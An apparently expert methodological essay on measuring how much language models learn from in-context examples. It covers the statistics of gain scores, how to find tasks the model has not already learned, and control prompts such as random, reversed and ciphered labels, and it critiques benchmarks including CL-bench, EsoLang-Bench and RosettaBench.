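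Suppose both scores have a good reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8 because strong models do well in both conditions. The gain's reliability is then only (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. If each score has a variance of 1, 0.1 of that is error. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real differences between models, but the error variances add up to 0.2. The gain has a total variance of 0.4, so half of the variation in gains is noise. *The reliability paradox* describes the same effect in psychological experiments that subtract a baseline from each participant's result.

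The correlation in this formula is across models, whereas pairing helps when scores correlate across questions. A study can therefore measure each model's gain precisely and still rank the models poorly. If twenty models all truly gained 30 points, the reliability of their gains would be zero no matter how many questions the tester used. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* acknowledges that gains can be reliable when both scores are reliable and people truly change by different amounts. For a claim about one model's gain, the standard error is the relevant figure.

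### Examples, order and format

The formulas so far treat the prompt as fixed. But if all 200 questions follow the same sixteen examples, an unlucky choice of examples affects all of them, and adding questions doesn't reduce that error.

Early studies found that the order of examples and the format of a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. An order that gave one model 88.7% gave a smaller one 51.6%. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing only the format could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by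 up to 76 percentage points.

Typical effects in more recent models are much smaller. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across sets. For GPT-5-nano, the standard deviations were 2.3 points across orders and 2.0 across sets. Together, the two sources could add as much as 3 points of error to a gain measured with a single prompt. Combined in quadrature, this would raise the 3.9 points in the paired gluv test to about 4.9.

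Scores on reasoning problems can be less stable. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models worked solutions as examples and concluded that order matters more as the number of examples grows. With 32 solved geometry problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 22%, with a standard deviation of 8 points across orders. But in their own repeat of the experiment, the standard deviation for the newer Qwen3-14B on number theory did not grow. It was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128. Each figure comes from only five orders, so the true standard deviation could be nearly three times as large.

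Order can still matter a lot in other uses of a prompt. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) found gaps of at least 40 points between the best and worst arrangements when recent models processed many inputs together. But those inputs were the material to be judged, and the researchers arranged them in deliberate patterns.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested how format and wording affect Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both now about a year old, by altering multiple-choice questions without changing the right answer. The largest drop in accuracy, averaged over four kinds of alteration, was 2.6 points for Claude and 5.1 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Typos and similar damage to words lowered both models' accuracy the most. Among six open models, a single alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Such effects may not cancel in a gain, because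 a format may suit the prompt with examples better than the one without.

Some apparent sensitivity to prompt format comes from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2 on a set of science questions with twelve prompt templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the templates was 28 points under a rigid scoring rule, but 0.5 points when another model judged whether the answers were correct. Scoring answers by their content therefore comes before averaging over formats.

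The simplest way to average over examples is to draw a new random set, in random order, for every question. The ordinary standard error across questions then includes the variation between prompts. To measure that variation, the tester can instead run all the questions with each of several sets, and repeat one set unchanged to see how much of the difference between sets is run-to-run noise.

### Why tasks are the unit

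Ten thousand gluv questions would give a very precise gain for gluv, but they would not show how well the model learns other new operations. For a claim about new tasks in general, the tasks are the sample. The standard error of the average gain is then

SE = √[(τ² + σ²/m) / T]

where T is the number of tasks, m is the number of questions in each, τ is the standard deviation of the true gains across tasks, and σ² is the variance of the changes on single questions within a task. The table assumes that τ is 20 points and, with scores as fractions, that σ² is 0.3, about what it was for gluv.

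| Tasks | Questions per task | Total questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.6 |

With 20 tasks, asking ten times as many questions barely reduces the error. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over 100 tasks nearly halves it. A tester who ignored the grouping of questions by task would report an error of about 1.8 points for every design with 1,000 questions.

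If all tasks have the same number of questions, the calculation is simple: find the gain on each task, take the standard deviation of those gains, and divide by √T. For tasks of unequal size, Miller gives a clustered standard error. Let dᵢ be the change on question i, which is 1, 0 or −1, and let d̄ be the average over all n questions. Then

SE = (1/n) √[Σ over tasks (Σ over the task's questions (dᵢ − d̄))²]

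The inner sum adds the deviations within each task before squaring, so deviations in the same direction accumulate. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. With few tasks, an interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate is too narrow, even if the errors are clustered. With five tasks, it should extend about 2.8 standard errors on either side.

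For normalised gain or the area under a learning curve, a bootstrap is easier than a formula. The tester draws whole tasks at random with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the measure varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions rather than their paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, runs paired and clustered comparisons.

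Twenty versions of gluv with different extra amounts are closer to one task than to twenty, so tasks from one generator should share a cluster. Adding tasks also won't remove an error they all share, such as the effect of a single prompt template, but using several templates lets the tester estimate that effect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) identifies a similar limit in benchmarks graded by a language model, where part of the error remains however many questions the tester adds.

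### Gains produced by selection

A tester looking for unfamiliar tasks may keep those with the lowest zero-shot scores. Suppose the model's true score is 40% on each of 100 tasks, and the tester screens each with 50 questions. The ten lowest scores will average about 28% by chance. On new questions, still with no examples, the model would score about 40%, an apparent gain of 12 points that is due to regression to the mean. To avoid this error, the tester can measure S(0) again on new questions after choosing the tasks.

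*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 2,000 questions, with ten answers to each. Among the questions in the analysis, 163 that the older model usually got wrong improved reliably and none got worse, while 105 that it usually got right got worse and none improved. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Regression to the mean explains part of this pattern, but it would not predict that the newer model did worse in physics and better in three other subjects.

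Taking the best of several attempts can also inflate a gain. A model with a 40% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will get it right at least once in five independent attempts 92% of the time. If only the run with examples gets five attempts, most of the gain comes from the extra attempts. Reporting the best of several prompts inflates the gain in the same way, but less. If ten equally good prompts give scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will be about 4.6 points above the average by luck.

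Tuning the prompt on separate labelled data avoids that luck, but k doesn't count the examples used for tuning. Perez, Kiela and Cho call this tuned few-shot learning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). In true few-shot learning, the tester may choose the prompt using only the k examples. They compared the two on nine GPT models, using five examples and about twelve candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of fact. Prompts chosen on held-out data scored 5 to 7 points higher than prompts chosen with only the five examples, which did only slightly better than prompts picked at random. They suggest that prompts may seem to be worth many examples partly because people used many examples to tune them.

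These models are old, and current ones may depend less on a prompt's wording, but testers still need to count the labelled examples used to choose a prompt. Li and colleagues found an example order nearly as good as the best of 128, but by default they used 1,000 labelled questions to find it. A sixteen-shot score from such a prompt does not show what a model learns from sixteen examples. The tester should write the prompts for both conditions in advance, or tune them equally on other tasks.

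### Sizing a study

1. State the claim and choose δ, the smallest gain or difference between gains that would matter.
2. Run a pilot on about ten tasks, with several example sets and templates. Calculate s, the standard deviation across tasks of the gain or, for a comparison, of the difference between the two models' gains on each task.
3. Calculate the number of tasks from Miller's formula, with tasks in place of questions: T = 7.85 × s²/δ². This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ at the 5% level.
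4. Add questions and repeated answers until the noise within each task is small compared with the variation between tasks. After that, spend the money on more tasks.
5. Fix the prompts, the marking and the rule for choosing tasks before the main run, and use new questions for both conditions.

With 50 questions per task and the values in the table, s is about 21 points. Detecting an average gain of 10 points takes 37 tasks, and detecting one of 5 points takes 145. Detecting a 10-point difference between two models takes 37 tasks if their gains correlate at 0.5 across tasks, and 73 if they are uncorrelated. Ten pilot tasks give only a rough value of s, so planning for extra tasks is wise. With only one task, a tester can detect a 10-point gain using about 240 paired questions, but the result applies only to that task.

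## Finding tasks the model has not already learned

A large enough study can measure a gain precisely, but that precision doesn't help if the model already knew the tasks. Outsiders can't search a frontier model's training data, so a tester has to find or make tasks that are unlikely to be in it. There are five common ways to do this.

| Kind of task | What it protects against | How prior knowledge gets in |
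|---|---|---|
| Invented rules and facts | Recall of a known rule or answer | Inventors borrow from real games, laws and mathematics |
| Renamed or synthetic programming languages | Recall of code in the target language | The grammar and the algorithms may come from a familiar language |
| Procedural generation, where a program writes the tasks | Recall of particular questions | The model may have trained on the same generator or a similar one |
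| Little-documented human languages | Recall of words and translations | Related languages, loanwords and general knowledge of how grammars work |
| Material newer than the training cutoff | Recall of anything first published after that date | New documents repeat old ones, and developers state cutoffs loosely |

Most of this protection is temporary, because once a tester publishes an invented game, the next generation of models may train on it. A task generator lasts longer because it can produce new tasks at any time, but a developer could train a model on thousands of tasks from the same generator. The model would then be very familiar with the kind of question in the test, even if it had never seen the specific questions. Some testers instead use an obscure published task, such as the card game Earthborne Rangers. This saves the work of inventing one, but the task still appears in the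 training data, though rarely.

### CL-bench

The largest attempt to test models on new material is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026. It has 500 contexts, such as rulebooks, product manuals and sets of experimental data, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To make the content new, they invented it (a legal system for a fictional country, for example), altered real material such as historical events or scientific definitions, or chose niche and very recent material.

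These three methods have different risks. Niche material may still have been in the training data. Altered material contradicts what the model learned in training, so a wrong answer may mean that the model fell back on the old fact, even though it could have learned the new one had there been no conflict. Invented material is the safest, but a fictional legal system will probably still have courts, precedents and appeals, which the model already knows about.

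At launch, ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. To check that the tasks depended on the contexts, Dou and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without their contexts. It solved 0.9% of them, so the contexts raised its score by about 23 points.

The check shows that a model needs the context, but not that the knowledge in the context is new to it. One marking criterion requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* "as stated in Source 1". The film's budget may well have been in GPT-5.1's training data, but the model can't identify Source 1 without the context.

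The scoring also pushes the no-context score towards zero. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. Suppose a model without the context met each criterion with a probability of 75%, independently of the others. It would meet all of them only about 0.8% of the time, because

0.75^16.6 ≈ 0.008

A model could therefore have already learned most of what a task requires and still score below 1%. On the same assumption, a score of 23.7% corresponds to meeting about 92% of the criteria. These figures are rough, because real criteria are not independent and their number varies by task. The share of criteria met with and without the context would be a much better guide to how much the model had already learned.

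A low score on CL-bench can have causes other than poor learning. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failures involved format errors. Scores also fell as contexts got longer, with most models solving roughly 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but only 5–10% of those with contexts over 32,000. Dou and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows what a careful human reader would score under the same all-or-nothing marking.

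Few later scores are available. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists only MiniMax M3, at 20.5%, which is below GPT-5.1's launch score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. MiniMax M3 is not representative of the strongest models of late 2026, so the best score at launch, 23.7%, should not be treated as the current limit.

### Rare programming languages

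Programming tests are useful because a computer can check the answers and testers can set the same problems in a familiar language for comparison. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short problems in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. When Sharma and Chopra counted projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site, about 685,000 were tagged Python, 2,028 were tagged Brainfuck and 11 were tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

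The best models solved all 80 problems in Python but 0% to 11% in the esoteric languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by a reported 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.505). *EsoLang-Bench* concludes in its conference abstract that in-context learning mainly activates knowledge from training "rather than enabling genuine learning".

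The design does not support such a broad conclusion. The "zero-shot" prompt already contained full documentation of the language, with worked examples. For Brainfuck, these included programs that print "Hello World", add two digits and compute a factorial. The comparison therefore measures how much three more programs help a model that already has the documentation. Both scores include whatever the model learned from the documentation itself. Sharma and Chopra did not include a run without it, which would have shown how much that was.

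The scores were also too close to zero to reveal much. According to the published results, the five models solved 26 of 2,000 problems across the five languages without the extra examples and 31 with them, a rise of 0.25 percentage points, not 0.8. The largest change was on Befunge-98, a language whose programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, where GPT-5.4 went from two solved problems to seven. Even if GPT-5.4 still solved the original two, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.06.

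The three example problems that Sharma and Chopra list for each language also appear among the 80 test problems, although they write that the examples do not reveal solutions to test problems. A model that copied the programs from its prompt should therefore have solved at least three problems. In 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language, the model solved fewer, and no model solved any in Whitespace. Copying a program doesn't require learning the language, so someone should check the prompts and the scoring before anyone interprets these results.

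A follow-up shows how much the results depended on the set-up. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems in four of the languages to coding agents, which could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck in both studies, at the same reasoning setting.

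| What GPT-5.4 was given | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 2 |
| Documentation and three more examples | 2 |
| Up to five rounds of feedback from running the program | 5 |
| Agent tools, but it had to write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Agent tools, with no such restriction | 79 |

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell similarly. Much of the agents' success therefore came from turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. The 29 problems solved without this method are still far more than 2. But the agents had many more turns in which to reason and try things, so we can't attribute the difference to learning alone.

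Weaker agents needed more than the idea of generating the code from another language. Sharma and colleagues report that written advice to do this left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems, whereas a small library of ready-made Python helpers raised it to 64. Both were supplied without changing the model's weights, but the higher score doesn't mean Sonnet learned five times as much Brainfuck from the library, because the helpers did part of the work.

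The low scores in the first study therefore don't show that models can't learn an unfamiliar language from context. The high scores in the second could reflect what models already knew about Brainfuck, which dates from 1993 and has plenty of public code. These languages are also awkward by design, so it is hard to tell whether models struggle with them because they are rare or because they are difficult. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that separating the two would take a controlled test, with a synthetic language of matched complexity and varied amounts of exposure in training.

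### Python with every word replaced

*RosettaBench* (2026) comes closer to a task the model has not already learned. It takes 150 problems from programming contests and gives each its own version of Python, with up to 196 keywords, functions and symbols replaced by invented words. In one version, "def" becomes "spimgleox" and "print" becomes "kroumspor". The model sees six programs in both ordinary Python and the new version, then has to solve the problem in the new version. The benchmark's main measure, the "learning tax", is the model's score in ordinary Python minus its score in the new version.

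| Model | Python | Remapped | Learning tax | Share of Python score kept | Cost of remapped run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95% | 88.0% | 7.0 points | 93% | $21.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 44.7% | 40.3 points | 53% | $4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 29.3% | 45.7 points | 39% | $1.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32% | 3.3% | 28.7 points | 10% | $0.03 |

No model could guess that "kroumspor" means "print", so the zero-shot score in the remapped language should be close to zero. Nearly all of Gemini's 88% must therefore depend on the examples in its prompt, which is good evidence that it learned a new vocabulary from context. It did not have to learn how to program or how Python code is structured.

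The learning tax is harder to interpret. Gemma has a lower tax than Sonnet, even though it solved almost nothing in the remapped language, because its Python score was lower to begin with. The share of the Python score that each model kept gives a more sensible order. Gemini's run cost twelve times as much as GPT-5.4's. Prices vary between companies, but with a gap that large, Gemini probably reasoned for much longer, which may explain some of its lead.

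The six examples can also leave out words that the solution needs. One problem called for converting text to capitals, but the examples showed only the word for converting to lower case. Most models made up a word for the missing function, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash built the conversion out of words they had seen. The models could not have learned the missing word from the examples, so solving the problem took a clever workaround, although *RosettaBench* treats the result as the difference between learning and memorising. A tester who wants to measure vocabulary learning should make sure that the examples include every necessary word.

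The Python scores also need checking. They are all whole percentages, and several, including 95% and 85%, are impossible with 150 problems unless somebody rounded them. The Python runs may instead have used a different number of problems, in which case part of the tax could reflect harder or easier problems rather than the change of language.

Examples also help with other unfamiliar languages. In a 2025 experiment that Sharma and Chopra cite, Michael Wang and colleagues found that examples raised accuracy on Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Together, these results suggest that a model learns the new parts of a language from context most easily when the rest resembles something it has already learned.

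### Learning Kalamang from a book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. They scored the models' translations with chrF, which compares short runs of characters with those in a reference translation and has a maximum of 100. The best models reached 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials reached 51.6 and 57.0.

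Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the materials in its context, translated English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. Many readers concluded that the model had read the grammar and applied its rules.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested that account in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* The grammar book contains explanations of Kalamang and many example sentences with English translations. The researchers gave the models the explanations and the translated sentences separately. Almost all of the improvement came from the translated sentences, and the researchers found no evidence that the models could use the explanations effectively when translating. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on the sentence pairs did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

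The models had hardly seen Kalamang before, so they must have learned the words from the context, and the result still can't be explained as task recognition. But the ablation suggests that they learned words and patterns from the translated sentences rather than the rules of a grammar. Comparing scores with and without the book could not have revealed this, because learning either one would produce a large gain. The ablation used models that are now old. Current models, which reason at length before answering, may get more from the grammar explanations, so a tester should repeat the ablation before applying the finding to a newer model.

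### Linguistics puzzles without the clues

Puzzles from linguistics olympiads pose a similar challenge on a smaller scale. Contestants see words or sentences in a little-known language with their translations, work out the rules, and use them to translate new examples. Bean, Hellsten and colleagues (2024) collected 1,133 such questions in over 90 languages for their benchmark *LingOly*. As a no-context baseline, they also gave the model the questions without the sentences needed to work out the answers.

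On the harder problems, the best model answered 38.7% correctly with the clues and about 14% without them, a gain of 24.7 points. Lucky guesses, knowledge of the language and memory of a published solution could all have contributed to the score without clues, which was more than a third of the full score. Reporting only the 38.7% would wrongly credit that portion to reasoning from the clues.

Subtracting this baseline has the same limitation as subtracting S(0), because prior knowledge that the model can use only after seeing the clues still contributes to the gain. This knowledge could be a common pattern, such as marking plurals with a suffix, or a memorised solution. A later version of the benchmark respells the puzzles with a substitution cipher to try to stop models from using memorised solutions.

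### New surface, familiar structure

Consider a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. It looks like a test of arithmetic. But the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

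The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, because choosing three numbers that add up to 15 corresponds to getting three in a row. A player who notices this can use what they already know about noughts and crosses, such as taking the centre first. If a model's play suddenly improved after a few games, the improvement might come from making this connection rather than from learning a new strategy.

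Such a game can be familiar to a model even if a search of the whole training set doesn't find its rules. A text search only finds matching words, but a model can learn the same structure from text with different words, in another language, or from thousands of similar tasks. For example, EsoLang-Bench includes the Josephus problem, in which people standing in a circle are eliminated one by one. The web may have very few solutions in Befunge-98, but it has a great many in Python, and a model that knows one of those only has to translate it.

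Prior knowledge can lower a model's score on a new task as well as raise it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied how two models played games they had not seen before, and found that one of the three common failures was mistaking the game for a different one from the training data. A poor result on a new task therefore doesn't prove that the model had no relevant knowledge.

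Whether a task is new enough therefore depends on the claim. RosettaBench uses random words, so it is new enough to test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar vocabulary, but not whether it can learn to program. To test whether a model can learn a rule, the rule itself has to contain something the model could not have known, like the randomly drawn extra amounts in the second version of gluv.

### A novelty checklist

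These tests are cheap compared with a full study, and a tester can run them on a few dozen questions before measuring any gain.

1. **State what is new.** List the words, facts, rules and combinations of rules that the model is supposed to learn, and separately the skills it may bring from training. The claim should be about the first list only.
2. **Search for the idea as well as the wording.** Look for the rule under other names, and ask a specialist what it resembles. Asking the model itself is also worthwhile, but a model that recognises nothing may still know the rule.
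3. **Remove the context.** Give the model the questions without the rules or examples, using the same marking and format instructions. Compare the result with chance, and report partial credit so that all-or-nothing marking can't hide what the model knows.
4. **Score the nearest familiar rule.** Work out what a solver would get by applying ordinary addition to gluv, or ordinary Python habits to a new language. If that solver does well, add questions on which the old rule and the new one give different answers.
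5. **Check that the context is sufficient.** Have a person, or a simple program, solve the questions using only what the model will see. This catches missing words and undefined terms.
6. **Set the same problems in a familiar form.** If the model fails in Python too, the problems are too hard to show whether it learned the new language.
7. **Compare the examples with the test questions.** Remove any overlap, including problems that differ only in their wording, and switch off web search.
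8. **Repeat the checks for each new model.** Keep some tasks private, and record when the others were published. A task that was new to last year's models may be in the training data of this year's.

If a task fails one of these tests, we know of a way the model could have already learned it. Passing them all makes prior learning less likely, but only a complete record of the training data could rule it out. Researchers can have such a record for, say, a model trained only on old text.

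## Control prompts that separate learning from recognising

Even when nobody can check a model's training data, a tester can change the examples in the prompt and measure how much of the gain remains. Each changed prompt is a control condition that matches the main prompt but leaves out some of the information the model could have learned from. If the score stays the same without that information, something else produced the gain.

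Researchers have mostly used these controls on classification tasks, in which each example pairs an input with a label, such as a film review marked positive or negative.

| Control | What it removes | What a gain over the zero-shot score means |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Everything except the instruction | This run supplies the zero-shot score |
| Inputs without labels | The possible answers, their format and the pairing | Typical inputs helped, perhaps by showing the topic or bringing back memorised text |
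| Random labels | The pairing of inputs with labels | The model recognised the task or picked up the format |
| Reversed labels | The help of prior knowledge, which now gives wrong answers | The model followed the new rule, but only if it scores above chance by that rule |
| Arbitrary symbols as labels | The meaning of the labels | The model learned which symbol stands for which class |
| Altered inputs | The familiar wording of the questions | The model learned the alteration, or relied on the words left intact |

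### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, including GPT-3, on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, so most of the gain from examples remained. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain even when every label was wrong.

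Other parts of the examples mattered more. Using unrelated sentences as inputs lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way. With inputs but no labels, models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues think seeing pairs leads the model to complete the next pair. A control with inputs alone therefore removes the format along with the labels, and can make recognition look weaker than it is.

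Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, their results suggest that models "do not learn new tasks at test time". *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) narrowed that conclusion by re-examining the experiments and finding that labels mattered more in some settings than in others. Min and colleagues also report a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on one financial dataset. Their tasks were mostly familiar ones, such as judging sentiment, where the model had little to learn from the labels.

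With a random-label run, a tester can split the gain into two parts:

G(k) = [S(k) − S_random(k)] + [S_random(k) − S(0)]

The first bracket estimates task learning, and the second covers recognition and format. The split is approximate because a model that learns well from examples can also learn from the random labels, which lowers S_random and makes task learning look larger. If the first bracket is close to zero, the model may already have been able to do the task.

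Shuffling the correct labels among the examples is better than drawing new ones, because it preserves how often each label occurs. When Min and colleagues drew random labels at their true frequencies, the drop in scores was even smaller. Shuffling also works for open answers like those in gluv.

### Reversed labels

With random labels, the tester still marks answers by the original rule. With reversed labels, the prompt labels every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", and the tester marks answers by the reversed rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found that small models ignored reversed labels while large ones could follow them, even though large models may hold stronger prior knowledge.

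Size does not clearly separate models that can learn reversed labels from those that can't. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gave models as many examples as its set-up allowed, but they usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, so prior knowledge was still influencing their predictions.

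A model's score under reversed labels can rise even if it hasn't learned the reversed rule. For example, a model that classifies 90% of reviews correctly without examples has a zero-shot score of 10% when the labels are reversed. If the examples only make it guess at random, its score rises to 50%, a gain of 40 points. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the reversed label on 51.6% and 52.6% of reviews in two datasets, which is about what guessing would give. The paper also reports that the models' "semantic override rate" was exactly zero, but no other result was possible, because the measure counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

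A model that scores low on reversed labels may still be able to learn from examples. Wei and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions strengthened their use of label meanings more than their ability to learn new pairings of inputs and labels. A model trained as an assistant may also treat reversed labels as the user's mistakes.

### Arbitrary symbols

Replacing "positive" and "negative" with symbols such as 0 and 1 avoids this conflict. Pan and colleagues compared correct labels, random labels and symbols on 16 classification datasets, using models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They reassigned the symbols for each test question because the models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

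Scores with random labels were already well above chance for the smallest models and hardly rose with model size or more examples, while scores with symbols rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, the largest OPT model tested, did as well with symbols as with the real labels. Larger models learned more from the labels, which explains much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues, most of whose experiments used 16 examples and models of at most 13 billion parameters.

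But the symbols make only part of the task new. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn which symbol stands for which class. With two classes there are two possible matches, so one clear example could be enough to show which is right. On harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, Pan and colleagues found that scores with symbols improved less with model size.

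### Swapping words by a code

Symbols also leave the inputs readable, so the model can recognise the task from them. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead replaced some of the words in the inputs with other words, using one of two codes.

The reversible code always replaces a word with the same word, such as "school" with "apple", and no two words share a replacement, so a model that works out the code can recover the original text. For the irreversible code, the researchers drew a new replacement each time. "School" might become "apple" in one example and "window" in the next, so there is no code to learn. Both codes replace the same set of words, so any difference in accuracy should come from the consistency of the replacements.

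Fang and colleagues swapped only words of similar frequency, because models handle common words better than rare ones. They also favoured examples containing the swapped words from the test question, so that the model could learn the relevant part of the code. The table shows how well Llama 3.1 8B classified Amazon reviews of beauty products with 60% of its vocabulary swapped.

| Examples | Reversible code (%) | Irreversible code (%) | Gap (points) |
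|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.8 | 63.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 67.6 | 61.8 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 72.3 | 64.7 | 7.6 |
| 25 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 82.6 | 72.5 | 10.1 |

On its own, the column for the reversible code looks like the learning curve of a model cracking a code. But accuracy also rose by 9.4 points when there was no code to crack. Subtracting that rise gives

(82.6 − 67.8) − (72.5 − 63.1) = 14.8 − 9.4 = 5.4 points

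Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore had other causes. The model could still read the words that the code left unchanged, and more examples probably helped it recognise the task and use the right two labels.

The 5.4 points cover only what the sixth to fiftieth examples added. Fang and colleagues measure learning by the whole gap, which is 10.1 points at fifty examples. That figure is right if scores on the two codes are equal with no examples. The published results begin at five examples, so a tester repeating the experiment should add a zero-shot run for each code to check this.

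With 1,000 test reviews, the 5.4-point increase in the gap would have a standard error of about 2.8 points if each of the four scores came from one independent run. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because the researchers averaged three runs and used the same reviews for both codes. The steady widening of the gap is better evidence than its two end points, because individual scores fluctuate.

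The same subtraction leaves much less elsewhere. The next table shows how the gap changes between 5 and 50 examples for the original model and the version trained to follow instructions.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Instruct version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | +5.4 | +0.3 |
| SST-2, film reviews | +3.9 | +2.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.2 | −1.3 |

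The Instruct model did have a gap on Amazon reviews of 5.3 points with five examples and 5.6 with fifty, so it may have learned what it could from the first few. Across four models given 20 examples, the gaps ranged from −0.5 to 9.5 points. Most were positive, and many were statistically significant by McNemar's test. The paper marks OLMo's 0.2-point gap on HellaSwag as significant, but it is not evidence of learning, because the model scored about 26% under both codes and guessing gives 25%.

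A gap shows that the model used the consistency of the code, but it may not have deciphered any words. If "disappointed" always becomes "instance", a model could learn that reviews containing "instance" are negative without working out what the word stands for. It could even copy the label from a single example that shares the word. Choosing examples that share words with the test question makes this copying easier.

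Fang and colleagues also examined Llama's internal layers. As the prompt went on, the later layers came to favour the replacement word over the original with the reversible code, but not with the irreversible one. This is consistent with Llama learning the code, but simple repetition could have had the same effect, because the replacement kept appearing in the prompt while the original never did.

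The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the gaps were no larger at 70 billion than at 8 billion. Most of the underlying tasks were familiar, such as judging sentiment, so the experiment measures how well a model learns a code for a task it probably already knows. Fang and colleagues argue that small gaps don't prove weak learning, because the codes make the tasks much harder.

### Examples that bring back memorised text

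Golchin and colleagues tested memory directly by giving GPT-4 the first part of an item from a dataset and asking for the rest. With no examples in the prompt, it reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items exactly or almost exactly, depending on the dataset. The range rose to 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 other items as examples, and to 24% to 75% with 100 or 200.

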